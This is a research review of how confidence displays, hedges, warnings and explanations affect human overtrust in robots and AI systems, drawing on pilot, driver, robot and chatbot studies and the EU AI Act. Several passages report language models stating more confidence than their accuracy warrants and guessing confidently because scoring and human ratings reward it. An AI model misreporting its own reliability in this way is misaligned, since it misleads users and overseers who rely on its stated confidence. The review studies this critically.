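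Suppose a machine is right 80% of the time and a user working alone is right 70% of the time. If the machine shows 80% confidence in every case, the signal is honest on average, but the user can't tell which answers to doubt. The best they can do is follow the machine every time and score 80%. Now suppose it shows 95% confidence on half of the cases and 65% on the rest, and both figures are accurate. If the user is right 70% of the time on both halves, they can follow the machine on the first half and decide the second half alone, which raises their score to 82.5%, the average of 95% and 70%.

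The table adds a machine that is right just as often on each half but shows confidence figures that are too high. The Brier score is the average squared gap between confidence and outcome, counting a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0. A lower score is better.

| Confidence shown | Expected calibration error | Brier score | Score of a user who believes the figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% on every case | 0 | 0.160 | 80% |
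| 95% on half, 65% on the rest | 0 | 0.138 | 82.5% |
| 99% on half, 90% on the rest | 14.5 points | 0.170 | 80% |

The overconfident machine leads the user to follow it on the harder half, where they would do better alone. But a user who kept a record of its results would learn that "90%" means 65%, and could score 82.5% again. Developers can make the same correction in advance by rescaling the figures to match the machine's results on test cases with known answers. Poor resolution is harder to fix than poor calibration. Rescaling can't help the machine that always shows 80%, because it gives every case the same figure.

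The benefit of resolution also depends on the user. Someone who is right only 60% of the time on the harder half should follow the machine there too, so the better signal would not raise their score. They could still use it to decide when to look for a third opinion.

### Where the figures come from

A language model writes text in tokens (words or parts of words) and computes a probability for each possible next token. On a multiple-choice question, the probability of the letter B can serve as the model's confidence in answer B. This works less well for free text, because longer sentences have lower probabilities and a model can word the same answer in many ways.

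Another method is to ask the same question several times and see how often the answers agree. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) describe asking a model three times for Kalai's birthday, with an instruction to answer only if it knew. It gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, although the birthday is in autumn. Any one of these dates might have looked like knowledge, but the disagreement between them shows that the model was guessing. Agreement is weaker evidence of knowledge than disagreement is of guessing, because a model can give the same wrong answer every time. Repeated sampling also takes several times as much computation.

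Users can also ask a model how confident it is. *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026), a position paper, argues that the reply is only more text, because the model has learned how people express confidence but not how often they are right when they do.

Some evidence supports this objection, but there is also evidence that models have better information about their accuracy than they report. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) found a well-calibrated estimate of accuracy in the models' internal activity, while the confidence the models stated depended on a separate, almost unrelated pattern. Using the internal estimate to adjust the stated figure improved calibration four to seven times. This method requires access to a model's internal workings, which ordinary users don't have.

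### Robots that ask for help

Conformal prediction is a statistical method that turns rough confidence scores into a rule with a known error rate. Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023), in *Robots That Ask For Help*, used it to decide when a robot should stop and ask. In their example, someone tells a robot to put "the bowl" in the microwave when there is a plastic bowl and a metal one on the counter. The method has four steps:

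1. A language model lists four possible next actions, and the software adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here".
2. The model chooses among the five, and its token probabilities for the five letters become their scores.
3. The researchers have already run 400 example tasks with known right answers. They use the scores of those answers to set a threshold that the right action will pass in, say, 85% of tasks.
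4. The robot keeps every option that passes the threshold. If only one remains, it acts. Otherwise it asks a person to choose.

If both bowls pass, the robot asks which one the person meant. The 85% guarantee holds even if the model's own probabilities are badly calibrated, because the threshold comes from the model's record on the examples. (Ren and colleagues made the threshold slightly stricter, in case the 400 examples happened to be unusually easy.)

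The researchers tested a real robot in an office kitchen, aiming for a correct plan in 85% of tasks. The robot chose a correct plan in 87%, compared with 62% when it never asked for help. It asked for help in 67% of tasks, while a simpler rule that added up the model's raw probabilities needed help in 81% to do equally well. With GPT-3.5 as the planner and no physical robot, the system also chose a correct plan in 87% of tasks, but it had to ask for help in 86%.

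A robot with a poor model can therefore meet its guarantee by asking almost every time. That is honest but not very useful, and people who have to answer constantly may stop reading the question. Careless answers would break the guarantee, which assumes that people choose correctly when the robot asks.

The guarantee also assumes that the robot has identified the objects around it correctly and can carry out its plan. In the kitchen it completed only 76% of tasks, although it had a correct plan for 87%. Most importantly for overtrust, new tasks have to resemble the examples used to set the threshold. If developers set a guide robot's threshold using ordinary tours of a building, the guarantee would not apply in a corridor full of smoke. Because 85% is an average over all tasks, the robot could also do much worse on rare, dangerous ones.

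### Showing failure by movement

A robot that can't do something may just stop, and onlookers may not understand why. In pilot studies for the online mazes, people did not realise that a robot that kept running into a wall had failed. In *Expressing Robot Incapability*, Kwon, Huang and Dragan (2018) designed movements that show what a robot is trying to do and why it can't.

Their software first works out how the robot's hand would have moved if the task had succeeded. It then looks for a smooth movement in which the elbow, shoulder and base go in that direction while the hand stays in place. A robot gripping a cup that is too heavy to lift raises its elbow, and one pushing a shelf that won't move leans towards it. The robot makes the movement quickly, returns more slowly, and does this three times.

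The researchers showed 120 people online videos of a robot attempting five impossible tasks. Half saw the new movements, and half saw the robot repeatedly back away and return to the point where it had failed. When participants ranked four possible goals, 95% of those who saw the new movements put the right one first, compared with 60% of the others. Those who saw the new movements also ranked the right cause of the failure higher, on average about second out of five, while the others ranked it about third.

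The raised elbow is a kind of acting, since it does nothing to lift the cup, but it is honest because it leaves people with a true belief about what the robot can't do. Participants also rated the expressive robot as more trustworthy and were more willing to work with it, even though neither robot could do the task. This may be sensible, since a partner that shows its limits is easier to help. The study did not test whether people also came to expect more of the robot at other tasks, which would be overtrust.

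The method covers only tasks in which the hand can't move as it should, and the robot has to detect that it is stuck. It can't reveal a mistake the robot has not registered, such as when a guide robot mistakes the wrong room for the right one.

### How well current language models signal doubt

Recent studies have tested both the confidence figures that models give when asked and the doubt they express unprompted. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) reports confidence figures from 15 models on 200 questions. Larger models and those that reasoned for longer were generally better calibrated, but newer models were not always better calibrated than older ones, and the most accurate model was not the best calibrated. Two models had better Brier scores than the one person who took the same test, but a single person is a weak standard for human calibration.

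Several models had worse Brier scores than calibrated random guessing despite reasonable accuracy, which can happen because the score heavily penalizes confident errors. On questions with four options, random guesses, each given 25% confidence, would score 0.1875. A model that was right 80% of the time but always gave 100% confidence would score 0.20, which is worse. Its answers would be far more useful than the guesses, but its confidence figures would be useless for deciding which answers to check.

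*Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) tested whether six frontier models could identify which answer a teenager had written. For five of them, stated confidence was either unrelated to whether they were right or tended to be higher when they were wrong. Average confidence differed greatly between models, so a high figure mainly indicated which model had produced it. This was one narrow task, and the same models might do better on questions of fact.

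Smaller and weaker models are often overconfident. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) finds that models with three to nine billion parameters state almost maximum confidence in more than 90% of their answers. Their token probabilities separate right answers from wrong ones much better than their stated confidence does. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) reports that all the main models it tested overstated their confidence on a hard test with ten options per question. Those models got only 16% to 29% of the questions right, so their results are a poor guide to the best current models.

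Few people are likely to ask a chatbot for its confidence as a percentage, so the doubt it expresses unprompted probably matters more for overtrust. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) found that models hedged, meaning they used wording that expressed doubt, in only 24.7% of wrong answers and 11.1% of right ones. The hedges were not much help, since 64.0% of hedged answers were wrong, but so were 40.2% of unhedged ones.

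These rates imply that about 44% of the answers were wrong, so a user who saw no hedge could lower their estimate of the risk of error by only four percentage points. Researchers measure resolution as the chance that a randomly chosen right answer comes with more confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A useless signal scores 0.5 and a perfect one scores 1. The models' hedging scored 0.56, while the earlier machine that shows 95% or 65% would score 0.73. So many answers were wrong that the questions were probably harder than most everyday ones, so the study can't show how often ordinary answers are wrong.

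Some of the questions didn't specify what they referred to, like the order about "the bowl". When models answered these anyway, they were wrong 52.0% of the time. They first stated an assumption or pointed out the missing information in only 27 of 471 such answers (5.7%). Asking what the user meant, as the kitchen robot did, would have been more honest.

### How training can reward confident guessing

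Some errors come from a model's initial training. Kalai and colleagues show mathematically that a model can be expected to make false statements even if its training text contains none. For example, if 20% of the birthdays in the text appear only once, they expect the model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong after this training. Their result doesn't explain why models guess when they could answer "I don't know."

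Kalai and colleagues blame the tests that developers use to compare models. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess can raise a model's score but can't lower it. Nine of the ten popular tests they examined gave no credit for "I don't know".

Suppose a model knows the answers to 60 of 100 questions and has a 25% chance of guessing each of the others correctly. It would score 60 if it admitted what it didn't know and about 70 if it guessed, so guessing would make it look like a better model.

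They propose telling the model how confident it should be before it answers, and setting a penalty to match. With a target of *t*, a wrong answer loses *t*/(1 − *t*) points. A model that answers with a probability *p* of being right has an expected score of *p* − (1 − *p*)*t*/(1 − *t*), which is above zero only if *p* is greater than *t*. At a target of 75%, the penalty is 3 points. (The paper gives 2, but its formula gives 3.) The guessing model would now score about −20, while the honest one would still score 60. The payment rule in the film-question experiments worked the same way, with a target of 50%.

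The mathematics is sound, but it concerns incentives. Kalai and colleagues did not train a model under the new scoring to test whether it guessed less. Their argument also explains guessing better than it explains confident wording, because a model loses no points for adding that it is unsure when a multiple-choice test scores only the final letter.

Human preferences may explain the confident wording. Developers train models on people's ratings of their answers, and *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) reports that raters often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones. Models learn to sound sure because that earns a higher reward. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* cites Xie and colleagues, who found that training models to imitate examples tends to keep their confidence in line with their accuracy, whereas training them with rewards makes them overconfident.

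### What developers ask of their models

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how the company wants its Claude models to behave, asks Claude to be calibrated, acknowledging uncertainty or ignorance when relevant and not conveying beliefs "with more or less confidence than it actually has". Too much hedging therefore also breaks the rule, and the document counts deliberately vague answers given to avoid controversy as a failure of honesty. It also forbids attempts to create false impressions, including through technically true statements and selective emphasis.

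OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, a commentary by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, lists "Express uncertainty" among the rules in the February 2025 version. That rule was a guideline, the level with the least authority, and "Do not lie" was one level higher. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) record that in August 2026 the company added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits" and clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises.

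These documents describe intended behaviour, which models don't always follow. OpenAI has tested how well its models comply with the whole Model Spec, and its later GPT-5 models scored in the mid-to-high 80s. Because the spec covers many other subjects, the score doesn't measure how often the models express doubt when they should. A direct test would compare how confident their ordinary answers sound with how often those answers are right.

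### False signals and misread ones

People can trust a machine too much because its signal is false or because they misunderstand a true one. If a machine shows 95% confidence but is right only 80% of the time, the signal is false, and its developer has to correct it. A machine that shows 70% confidence and is right 70% of the time gives a true signal, but a user might still take it to mean "safe to follow". In that case, the developer may need to change the display, or the user may need training.

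Researchers can separate the two by first checking the figures against the outcomes, and then asking users what they took the figures to mean. The images that exposed the biased model in Jabbour's experiment were true signals that clinicians largely failed to use. (How people respond to a true confidence figure is a separate question, which experiments on confidence displays address.)

The distinction is less clear when a signal is true only on a narrow reading. A machine may be right 90% of the time on its developer's test questions but much less often on the questions a particular user asks. If the developer knows this and still advertises 90%, the accurate figure gives users a false impression. Anthropic forbids Claude from misleading users with technically true statements, and a person held to the same rule would break it by doing what this developer does.

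Developers have commercial reasons to make a machine seem reliable, since customers are more likely to choose a product that appears to have the answer, and high scores on public tests attract attention. The name Full Self-Driving, for example, overstates what Tesla's system can do. But developers also lose customers when confident errors are discovered, especially businesses that have to pay for the damage. The incentive to exaggerate is therefore probably strongest where users rarely discover mistakes.

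OpenAI's release notes show how hard it can be to tell commercial pressure from good design. In March 2026, the company announced that it had updated its chat model GPT-5.3 Instant to reduce "unnecessary" caveats, and said the change reflected user feedback. Users may have disliked being told about real doubts, in which case removing the caveats would make answers more pleasant but less honest. But a caveat attached to every answer doesn't help users tell which answers are more doubtful, and removing it could make the remaining caveats more informative. The update also reduced "overly declarative phrasing", which suggests that OpenAI was not simply trying to make the model sound surer. The company could settle the question by publishing how often answers with and without caveats were wrong before and after the change.

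## Do confidence displays make people rely on the right answers?

Confidence displays can help people follow a machine's right answers and reject its wrong ones, but mainly when people have another source of information to use. Otherwise, a display may give them a more accurate opinion of the machine without improving their decisions.

A confidence display calibrates trust only if it reduces how often people follow wrong advice by more than it reduces how often they follow right advice. Suppose people follow 90% of a machine's right advice and 60% of its wrong advice. If a display cuts both figures by 20 points, it has only made people more suspicious, but if it cuts them to 85% and 40%, it has helped people tell good advice from bad.

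Even the second display can lower people's scores, for the same reason that checking a reliable advisor can. If each case has two possible answers and the machine is right in 90 of 100 cases, the display leads people to avoid 2 more of its errors but reject 4.5 more of its right answers. The display helps only if the machine is right less than 80% of the time.

Only some studies report both rates. Others report a final result, such as accuracy or stalls, that combines them. A few report only how much people trusted the machine, which is much weaker evidence.

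### Pilots who could see the aid's confidence change

Some of the best evidence for confidence displays comes from aviation. In *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*, McGuirl and Sarter (2006) had 30 instructor pilots each fly 28 approaches in a moving simulator, with a neural-network decision aid that helped them detect and handle ice on the aircraft. Half of the pilots knew only how reliable the aid was overall. The other half had a display that showed the aid's current confidence and its recent trend during the flight, according to slides from NDIA, a US defence-industry association.

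Pilots who saw the aid's changing confidence had significantly fewer stalls caused by icing. They were also more likely to reverse their first response when it wasn't working, and they estimated the aid's accuracy more precisely.

The number of stalls depends on both the advice pilots followed and the advice they rejected, so the display was useful on balance, but the result doesn't show how often pilots rejected right advice. If the aid was wrong often enough, general suspicion could also have prevented stalls, although the pilots' more precise estimates of its accuracy make this less likely. The reversals suggest a better explanation, which is that a pilot who knows the aid's confidence is low can treat the first response as a guess and then watch how the aircraft behaves.

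In *Supporting decision making and action selection under time pressure and uncertainty*, 27 pilots flew 20 simulated approaches with one of two icing aids or none. Accurate information helped pilots handle the ice, but those given inaccurate information did worse than pilots with no aid. The harm was especially large when the aid gave instructions instead of describing the state of the aircraft.

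Knowing only a machine's overall accuracy may not help people much. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants learned that an AI had been right about 76% of the time, but after seeing its answers, they were right 49.8% of the time. If the 76% held for these questions, they would have done far better by copying every answer. The more confident they had been in their own answer, the less likely they were to accept a conflicting one from the AI, so they seem to have given their own confidence more weight than the AI's record. The study was small, with about 27 participants, judging by its statistics.

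### Robots that report their confidence

Desai, Kaniarasu and colleagues (2013), in *Impact of robot failures and feedback on real-time trust*, studied how operators decide when to let a robot drive itself. The robot's reliability rose and fell during each run. Operators had to keep it on the right path without hitting anything while they did other tasks, and their pay depended on their performance. Their trust was slow to respond to changes in the robot's reliability, which is a good reason to tell them about those changes.

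Yanco, in *Designing Robots for Humans*, a set of slides by one of the researchers, compares 16 operators who saw the robot's confidence with 12 who did not. Those who saw it chose better when to use the robot's autonomy, so the display seems to have improved their reliance. They also switched modes more often and had a higher workload. Their trust was no different, which fits the weak link between trust ratings and behaviour in other research on automation. (A project report on Grantome, a database of research grants, states that this kind of feedback can improve trust, but it agrees about the workload.)

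The comparison is weak because operators with the display were 22 years old on average, while those without it were 37. The younger operators may have been better at steering a robot using a screen even without the display.

*Robot confidence and trust alignment* (Kaniarasu, Steinfeld and colleagues, 2013) describes ways to measure whether an operator's trust follows the robot's performance from moment to moment. An earlier paper by the same team, *Potential Measures for Detecting Trust Changes*, shows why this is difficult. Operators heard a warning message after each wrong turn, but of the 400 times they changed mode, only 39 followed a warning. Operators who heard more warnings before switching trusted the robot less but used its full autonomy more.

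The researchers suggest that these operators couldn't tell the robot's failures from their own, so they chose the easier way to drive. A simpler explanation is that operators who left the robot in charge for longer heard more warnings because it had more chances to take a wrong turn.

A robot can also assess a whole task instead of reporting its confidence continuously. *'I'm Confident This Will End Poorly'* describes an online study in which a simulated robot told its operator how well it expected to do compared with what the operator expected. The reports helped people recognise when they should rely on the robot, and improved their performance. A companion paper, *Investigating the Effects of Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment* (2022), describes a grid with debris that could throw the robot off course when it drove itself. Operators could avoid this by taking the controls, so it was fairly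 clear what to do when the robot warned that it would perform poorly.

Yanco concludes that robots should give feedback only when they are failing. The NDIA slides summarise a related test by Okamura and Yamada, who showed a cue only when a person's trust seemed to need correcting. Either approach should reduce the workload. But if a robot is silent whenever it detects no problem, its operator can't distinguish a good decision from a mistake the robot hasn't detected.

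### Uncertainty displays in cars

Drivers of partly automated cars face a similar choice. In a simulator experiment published in 2013, Helldin and colleagues had 59 people drive an automated car in snow. Drivers who saw a continuous display of how well the car could cope took control faster when they needed to than drivers without the display, but otherwise spent less time looking at the road. They therefore seem to have relied on the car more when it could cope and less when it couldn't.

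Beller, Heesen and Vollrath, also in 2013, showed drivers a symbol when the automation was uncertain. When the automation failed, these drivers had more time left before a possible collision than drivers without the symbol. They also trusted the car more, whereas the drivers in Helldin's experiment who saw the display trusted the car less. Behaviour improved in both experiments, so trust ratings alone would have been a poor way to judge whether the displays worked.

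Kunze and colleagues (2019) found that a display combining a stylised heartbeat with a number led to safer takeovers in a simulator. But it also raised drivers' workload and interfered with their other task, much as the robot's feedback increased its operators' workload. A display meant to direct drivers' attention also takes up some of it, because they have to look at it.

These benefits depend on the car detecting when it is likely to fail. An uncertainty display would have helped little in the Tesla crashes in glare or fog if the system had not detected that its cameras were impaired. It could even have made things worse, because a driver who has learned to look away when the display shows low uncertainty may be less likely to notice a failure that the car does not detect.

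### Better calibrated trust, same accuracy

People can respond sensibly to a confidence display and gain nothing from it. Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020), in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, asked 72 people to predict whether someone in a 1994 US census earned more than $50,000 a year. Participants saw eight facts about the person, such as age, occupation and marital status, and made a prediction. Then they chose between their own prediction and an AI's, earning 5 cents if right and losing 2 cents if wrong.

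Half of the participants also saw a number out of 10 showing how often the AI was right about similar people. These figures were well calibrated. Each participant judged 40 cases, spread evenly across five levels of confidence from 50% to 100%.

Without the confidence figures, participants chose the AI's prediction about equally often at every level of confidence. With them, they chose it significantly more often when its confidence was above 80%, with little difference below that. This held even for participants who had to choose without seeing the AI's prediction. But showing the figures did not significantly improve the accuracy of the final predictions.

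Both results can be true because the benefit depends on the gap in accuracy between the AI and the person. Suppose the AI is right with probability *m* and the person with probability *h*. If the person accepts the AI's answer in an extra share *s* of their disagreements, without knowing in which ones the AI is right, their accuracy rises by *s*(*m* − *h*). For example, if the AI is right 90% of the time and the person 80%, accepting its answer in an extra 20% of disagreements adds only 2 percentage points. If this happens at only two of the five confidence levels, the overall gain is less than one point, which would almost certainly be too small to detect in a study of 72 people.

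Knowing that the AI's confidence was low was little help to participants, because they were less accurate than the AI at every level of its confidence. The cases that were hard for the AI were also hard for them. On average, participants were right 65% of the time and the AI 75%.

Zhang and colleagues tried to give some participants an advantage by training a second AI that didn't use marital status, the most important fact, and telling them so. This made no significant difference, perhaps because the second AI was almost as accurate as the first (83% versus 84% on the developers' test). The researchers suggest that confidence scores may be more useful when people and machines make different mistakes. The icing experiment fits this, since pilots could feel and see how the aircraft responded to their actions.

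Zhang and colleagues grouped participants' choices by the AI's confidence, not by whether the AI was right, so their results don't give the two rates the test requires. But accuracy did not rise, as it should have if the confidence figures had made people much better at telling right advice from wrong.

### "I'm not sure, but"

A chatbot can express doubt in words as well as numbers. In *I'm Not Sure, But…*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) gave 404 people eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions. Of these people, 290 saw answers from a fictional AI search engine, with links to sources, and the other 114 saw no AI answers. The researchers had taken the answers from Microsoft's Copilot in July 2023 and picked the questions so that half of the answers were wrong. Everyone could search the web.

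One group saw the answers without hedges. For a second group, half of the answers began with a first-person hedge, such as "I'm not sure, but it seems to me". For a third group, half had an impersonal hedge, such as "It's not clear, but it seems like".

| | Gave the AI's answer when it was right | Gave the AI's answer when it was wrong | All questions answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI without hedges | 88.5% | 67.0% | 63.9% |
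| AI with first-person hedges | 90.2% | 52.2% | 72.8% |
| AI with impersonal hedges | 88.7% | 59.9% | 67.9% |
| No AI | 77.9% | 35.3% | 74.2% |

(The last row shows how often people reached the same answer as the AI without seeing it. The columns come from separate statistical models, so the first two don't average exactly to the third.)

By these figures, first-person hedges made people about 15 points less likely to follow wrong answers but no less likely to follow right ones. The overall gain in accuracy was statistically significant in a comparison the researchers had planned in advance, but they split the results by right and wrong answers only afterwards.

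Impersonal hedges had a smaller effect that could be due to chance. The difference between the two kinds of hedge was not significant either, so we can't conclude that first-person wording improves accuracy more.

The hedges seem to have worked by prompting people to check, even though the researchers placed them at random and they gave no information about which answers were wrong. When an answer had a first-person hedge, 34% of people said they had done their own web search, compared with 23% when it had none. The search could then reveal whether the answer was wrong.

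The hedges may also have made people more careful in general. When the AI was wrong and did not hedge, participants in the first-person group answered 44% of questions correctly, compared with 33% in the group that never saw a hedge.

However, people in the first-person group also followed right answers less often when those answers had a hedge, by about 4 points, compared with about 8 points for wrong answers. By the earlier arithmetic for checking advice, a hedge like this improves decisions only when an answer has less than roughly a 70% chance of being right. This estimate is rough, but it shows why resolution still matters. A chatbot that is right 95% of the time would make its users slightly less accurate by hedging at random, but could help them by hedging only when there is good reason to doubt the answer.

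People without the AI did best and took less time, about 1.6 minutes per question instead of 2.1. The hedges mainly offset the errors caused by an AI that was wrong half the time. They also made people less willing to use the system again, which is sensible with such a bad adviser but gives developers a reason to avoid hedges. Microsoft's design guide, *Linguistic uncertainty expressions*, recommends first-person hedges based on this experiment. It also warns that attempts to reduce overreliance can backfire and advises developers to test them with their own users.

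### What people think a chatbot knows

If a chatbot doesn't express doubt, people have to infer its reliability from the rest of the answer, and they do this badly. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) asked 301 people to estimate the chance that a language model's answers were right. Each person judged 40 answers from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 or GPT-4o. Much stronger models have since replaced all three.

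The models' internal probabilities distinguished right answers from wrong ones fairly well, scoring between 0.75 and 0.78, where 0.5 is no better than chance. People who read the models' ordinary explanations scored only about 0.59 to 0.60, and on multiple-choice questions they tended to overestimate the models' accuracy. The explanations therefore left out useful information about reliability that the internal probabilities contained.

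In a second experiment, the researchers varied how sure the model sounded and how long its explanations were. People were least confident in an answer when the model wrote "I am not sure", more confident when it wrote "I am somewhat sure", and most confident when it wrote "I am sure". They were also more confident when the explanation was longer. For GPT-3.5, long explanations were typically 115 words and short ones 34, while some answers contained only the statement of confidence. The extra words didn't help people tell right answers from wrong ones. People scored 0.54 on this with long explanations and 0.57 with only the statement of confidence, a difference that could be due to chance.

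Steyvers and colleagues then examined what happens when the wording matches the model's internal confidence. They used the cases from the second experiment in which the two happened to match, without testing new participants. In those cases, people's estimates were better calibrated and more accurately separated right answers from wrong ones.

But participants' own answers to the multiple-choice questions did not become more accurate, for much the same reason as in the income experiment. Most participants didn't know the subjects. They accepted the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different one, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions. They could tell that an answer was doubtful but had no good way to find a better one. Kim's participants could search the web, which is probably why even random hedges helped them.

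### How much the form of a hedge matters

Small differences in wording can have large effects. In an experiment with trivia questions, *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) found that people relied on 4% of the answers that began "I'm not sure, maybe it's" and 96% of those that began "I am certain it's". They relied on 52% of the answers that began "I'm pretty sure it's", but 80% of those that began "I'm pretty certain it's". If a developer trains a model to use "pretty sure" for answers that are right 80% of the time, users may well think those answers are much less likely to be right.

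In Kim's experiment, by contrast, a first-person hedge reduced agreement with an answer only slightly, from about 80% to 73%. This may be partly because Kim's hedges introduced a full answer with sources, whereas the trivia answers gave people little to go on besides the wording. Longer explanations make people more confident, so a detailed answer may weaken the hedge's effect.

Another option is to mark the doubtful parts of an answer. *Human Trust in AI Search* (2025), a large preregistered experiment by Li and Aral, tested coloured highlights that showed how confident an AI search engine was in parts of its answers. Pattern Playground's *Expressed uncertainty*, a guide for interface designers, reports that highlighting uncertain passages lowered trust in wrong answers, while invented citations raised it. But Li and Aral found that even highlights showing high confidence made people less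 willing to trust and share information, so much of the effect seems to have been general suspicion.

Some users may have misunderstood the highlights. Pattern Playground also describes interviews in which people interpreted the same confidence mark in conflicting ways. Some thought it meant that the system had already checked the answer, which would give them a reason to check less even when the mark was meant as a warning.

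### When the display itself is wrong

The benefits of a confidence display depend on its figures being roughly right, and users rarely notice when they aren't. Li, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, had 126 people identify the city in a photograph from three choices. Participants answered first, then saw an AI's suggestion with a confidence figure, and could change their answer. The AI was right 70% of the time in all three groups, but its average confidence was 60% for one group, 70% for another and 80% for the third.

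| AI's average confidence | Advice adopted | Gain in accuracy from the AI | Recognised how the AI's confidence compared with its accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% (too low) | 40.5% | 6.5 points | 12 of 42 |
| 70% (accurate) | 57.0% | 11.9 points | |
| 80% (too high) | 69.6% | 7.2 points | 11 of 42 |

When the AI's confidence figures were too high, people accepted more of its wrong advice, and when they were too low, people rejected more of its right advice. In both cases, people got about two-fifths less benefit than they could have had from the same AI with accurate figures.

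Participants chose among three descriptions of the AI (underconfident, well calibrated or overconfident), so random guessing would have been right a third of the time. Slightly less than a third recognised the problem, and most thought the confidence figures were about right. They received no feedback on whether the AI was correct, which made the problem hard to detect. Even with perfect feedback, someone would need to see more than 80 cases to clearly distinguish a gap between 70% and 80% from chance, and few people keep such a record of their chatbot's answers.

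In a second experiment with another 126 people, the researchers told participants whether the AI was overconfident, underconfident or well calibrated. They also gave feedback after each practice task and a summary of the AI's performance. About three-quarters of those whose AI was overconfident or underconfident now recognised this.

This did not significantly improve their results. A participant who knew that the figures were about 10 points too high could have subtracted 10 and used them as before. Instead, people trusted both the AI's predictions and its confidence less. Those with an overconfident AI accepted wrong advice less often than similar participants in the first experiment, but rejected right advice more often. Even people with an underconfident AI, who had learned that it was better than its figures suggested, trusted its predictions less.

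The information helped people judge the display more accurately, but it also made them less willing to use a machine that worked as well as before. Developers can avoid this by rescaling the confidence figures before anyone sees them.

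## Do warnings, explanations and admissions of error help?

Warnings and explanations reduce overtrust when they help people catch a particular mistake. They help much less, and can do harm, when they only describe the machine in general terms or make its advice sound more convincing. Admissions of error are riskier, because an apology can persuade people to follow a machine that is no more reliable than before.

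### General notices and timely cues

In the drone experiments, people followed the robot's random advice despite its general warning that it could be wrong. The word "verify" made no difference to the students in the simulated cockpit. A cue given at the right moment may help more than either.

*Adaptive trust calibration for human-AI collaboration* (Okamura and Yamada, 2020) compared general information with a cue that appeared only when people were relying on a machine too much. Participants flew a simulated drone along a road and inspected checkpoints for potholes. At each one, they could let the drone judge the picture or take a little longer and judge it themselves. The drone was right 90% of the time in good weather. After six checkpoints, a thunderstorm began and the drone's accuracy fell to 50%.

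The instructions explained that the drone's reliability could vary with the weather, and that people were right about 75% of the time. When the storm came, the screen grew dark, thunder sounded, and an indicator showed that reliability had dropped. Yet participants who had only these general warnings hardly changed what they did. They judged 15% of the pictures themselves before the storm and 22% during it, a difference that could be due to chance.

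Other participants also saw or heard a cue during the storm if they chose the drone after choosing it at one of the previous two checkpoints. The cue came just after they pressed the button, so it could affect only their later choices.

| Cue during the storm | People | Pictures they judged themselves | Correct inspections |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28 | 22% | 60% |
| Red warning triangle | 18 | 37% | 62% |
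| Cartoon drone with expressive eyes | 19 | 37% | 62% |
| Falling tone | 22 | 42% | 65% |
| "This choice might not be a good idea" | 29 | 63% | 72% |

Only the written message led to significantly more manual inspections than no cue. During the storm, people who judged the pictures themselves were right about 86% of the time, compared with 50% for the drone. Raising the share of manual inspections from 22% to 63% should therefore raise accuracy from about 58% to 73%. The observed accuracy was close to this, although the differences in accuracy could be due to chance.

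The written message was close to an instruction to press the other button, so people may have followed it without reconsidering how reliable the drone was. That does no harm when the cue is right, but the researchers never showed a cue while the drone was working well, so they could not test whether people would stop relying on a good drone just as readily. They also excluded 78 of the 194 people who started the experiment for inspecting too few checkpoints, mostly because those people had steered the drone off course. The remaining groups differed in size and may have differed in other ways.

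The method also requires a system that can detect when it is performing worse than its user would. Okamura and Yamada could meet this requirement because they had set the drone's accuracy themselves.

Constant information can work. A continuous confidence display helped pilots deal with ice, but the drone's users had only a few minutes to learn what their indicator meant. Researchers have since worked on choosing more precisely when to show a cue. *Self-assessment in machines boosts human Trust* describes the Predictive Reliance Calibrator, a method that estimates how likely a person is to rely on the machine with and without a cue, then compares the two estimates to decide whether to show the cue.

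### What EU law asks of overseers

The European Union's AI Act sets legal requirements for human oversight of "high-risk" systems, which include safety components of regulated products and AI used in areas such as education, asylum and criminal proceedings. According to the current text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, providers must supply these systems in a way that enables human overseers to "remain aware" of automation bias, the possible tendency to rely on a system's output automatically or too much. Overseers must also be able to understand a system's limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it.

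These requirements do not apply yet. They were due to take effect in August 2026 for the listed uses and August 2027 for AI in regulated products, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), dated 8 July 2026, amended the Act and postponed them. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for regulated products. The delay was partly because technical standards were late. By October 2026, standards bodies had published only one, on quality management, so providers still had no official standard for meeting Article 14.

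Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) point out in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that automation bias is the only cognitive bias the Act names, and that the Act does not explain how providers should make people aware of it. They see a considerable risk that providers will treat a simple notice as enough to meet this requirement, and argue that courts and regulators should read it as requiring measures that reduce the bias.

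The Act also puts this duty on the company that supplies the system, although many causes of automation bias lie in the workplace that uses it. The supplier can design the screen and write the instructions, but the employer decides how many cases each person handles and how much training they receive. Enforcement will also be difficult, because a regulator trying to prove that an overseer relied too much on a system often has to know the right decision, which in many cases nobody knows.

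There is little evidence that awareness alone changes behaviour. The best evidence comes from the cockpit experiments, in which training about automation bias reduced students' commission errors but not their omission errors. That training was much more extensive than a notice. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) cites clinical research in which prompts at the time of a decision improved diagnosis more than teaching clinicians about bias in advance.

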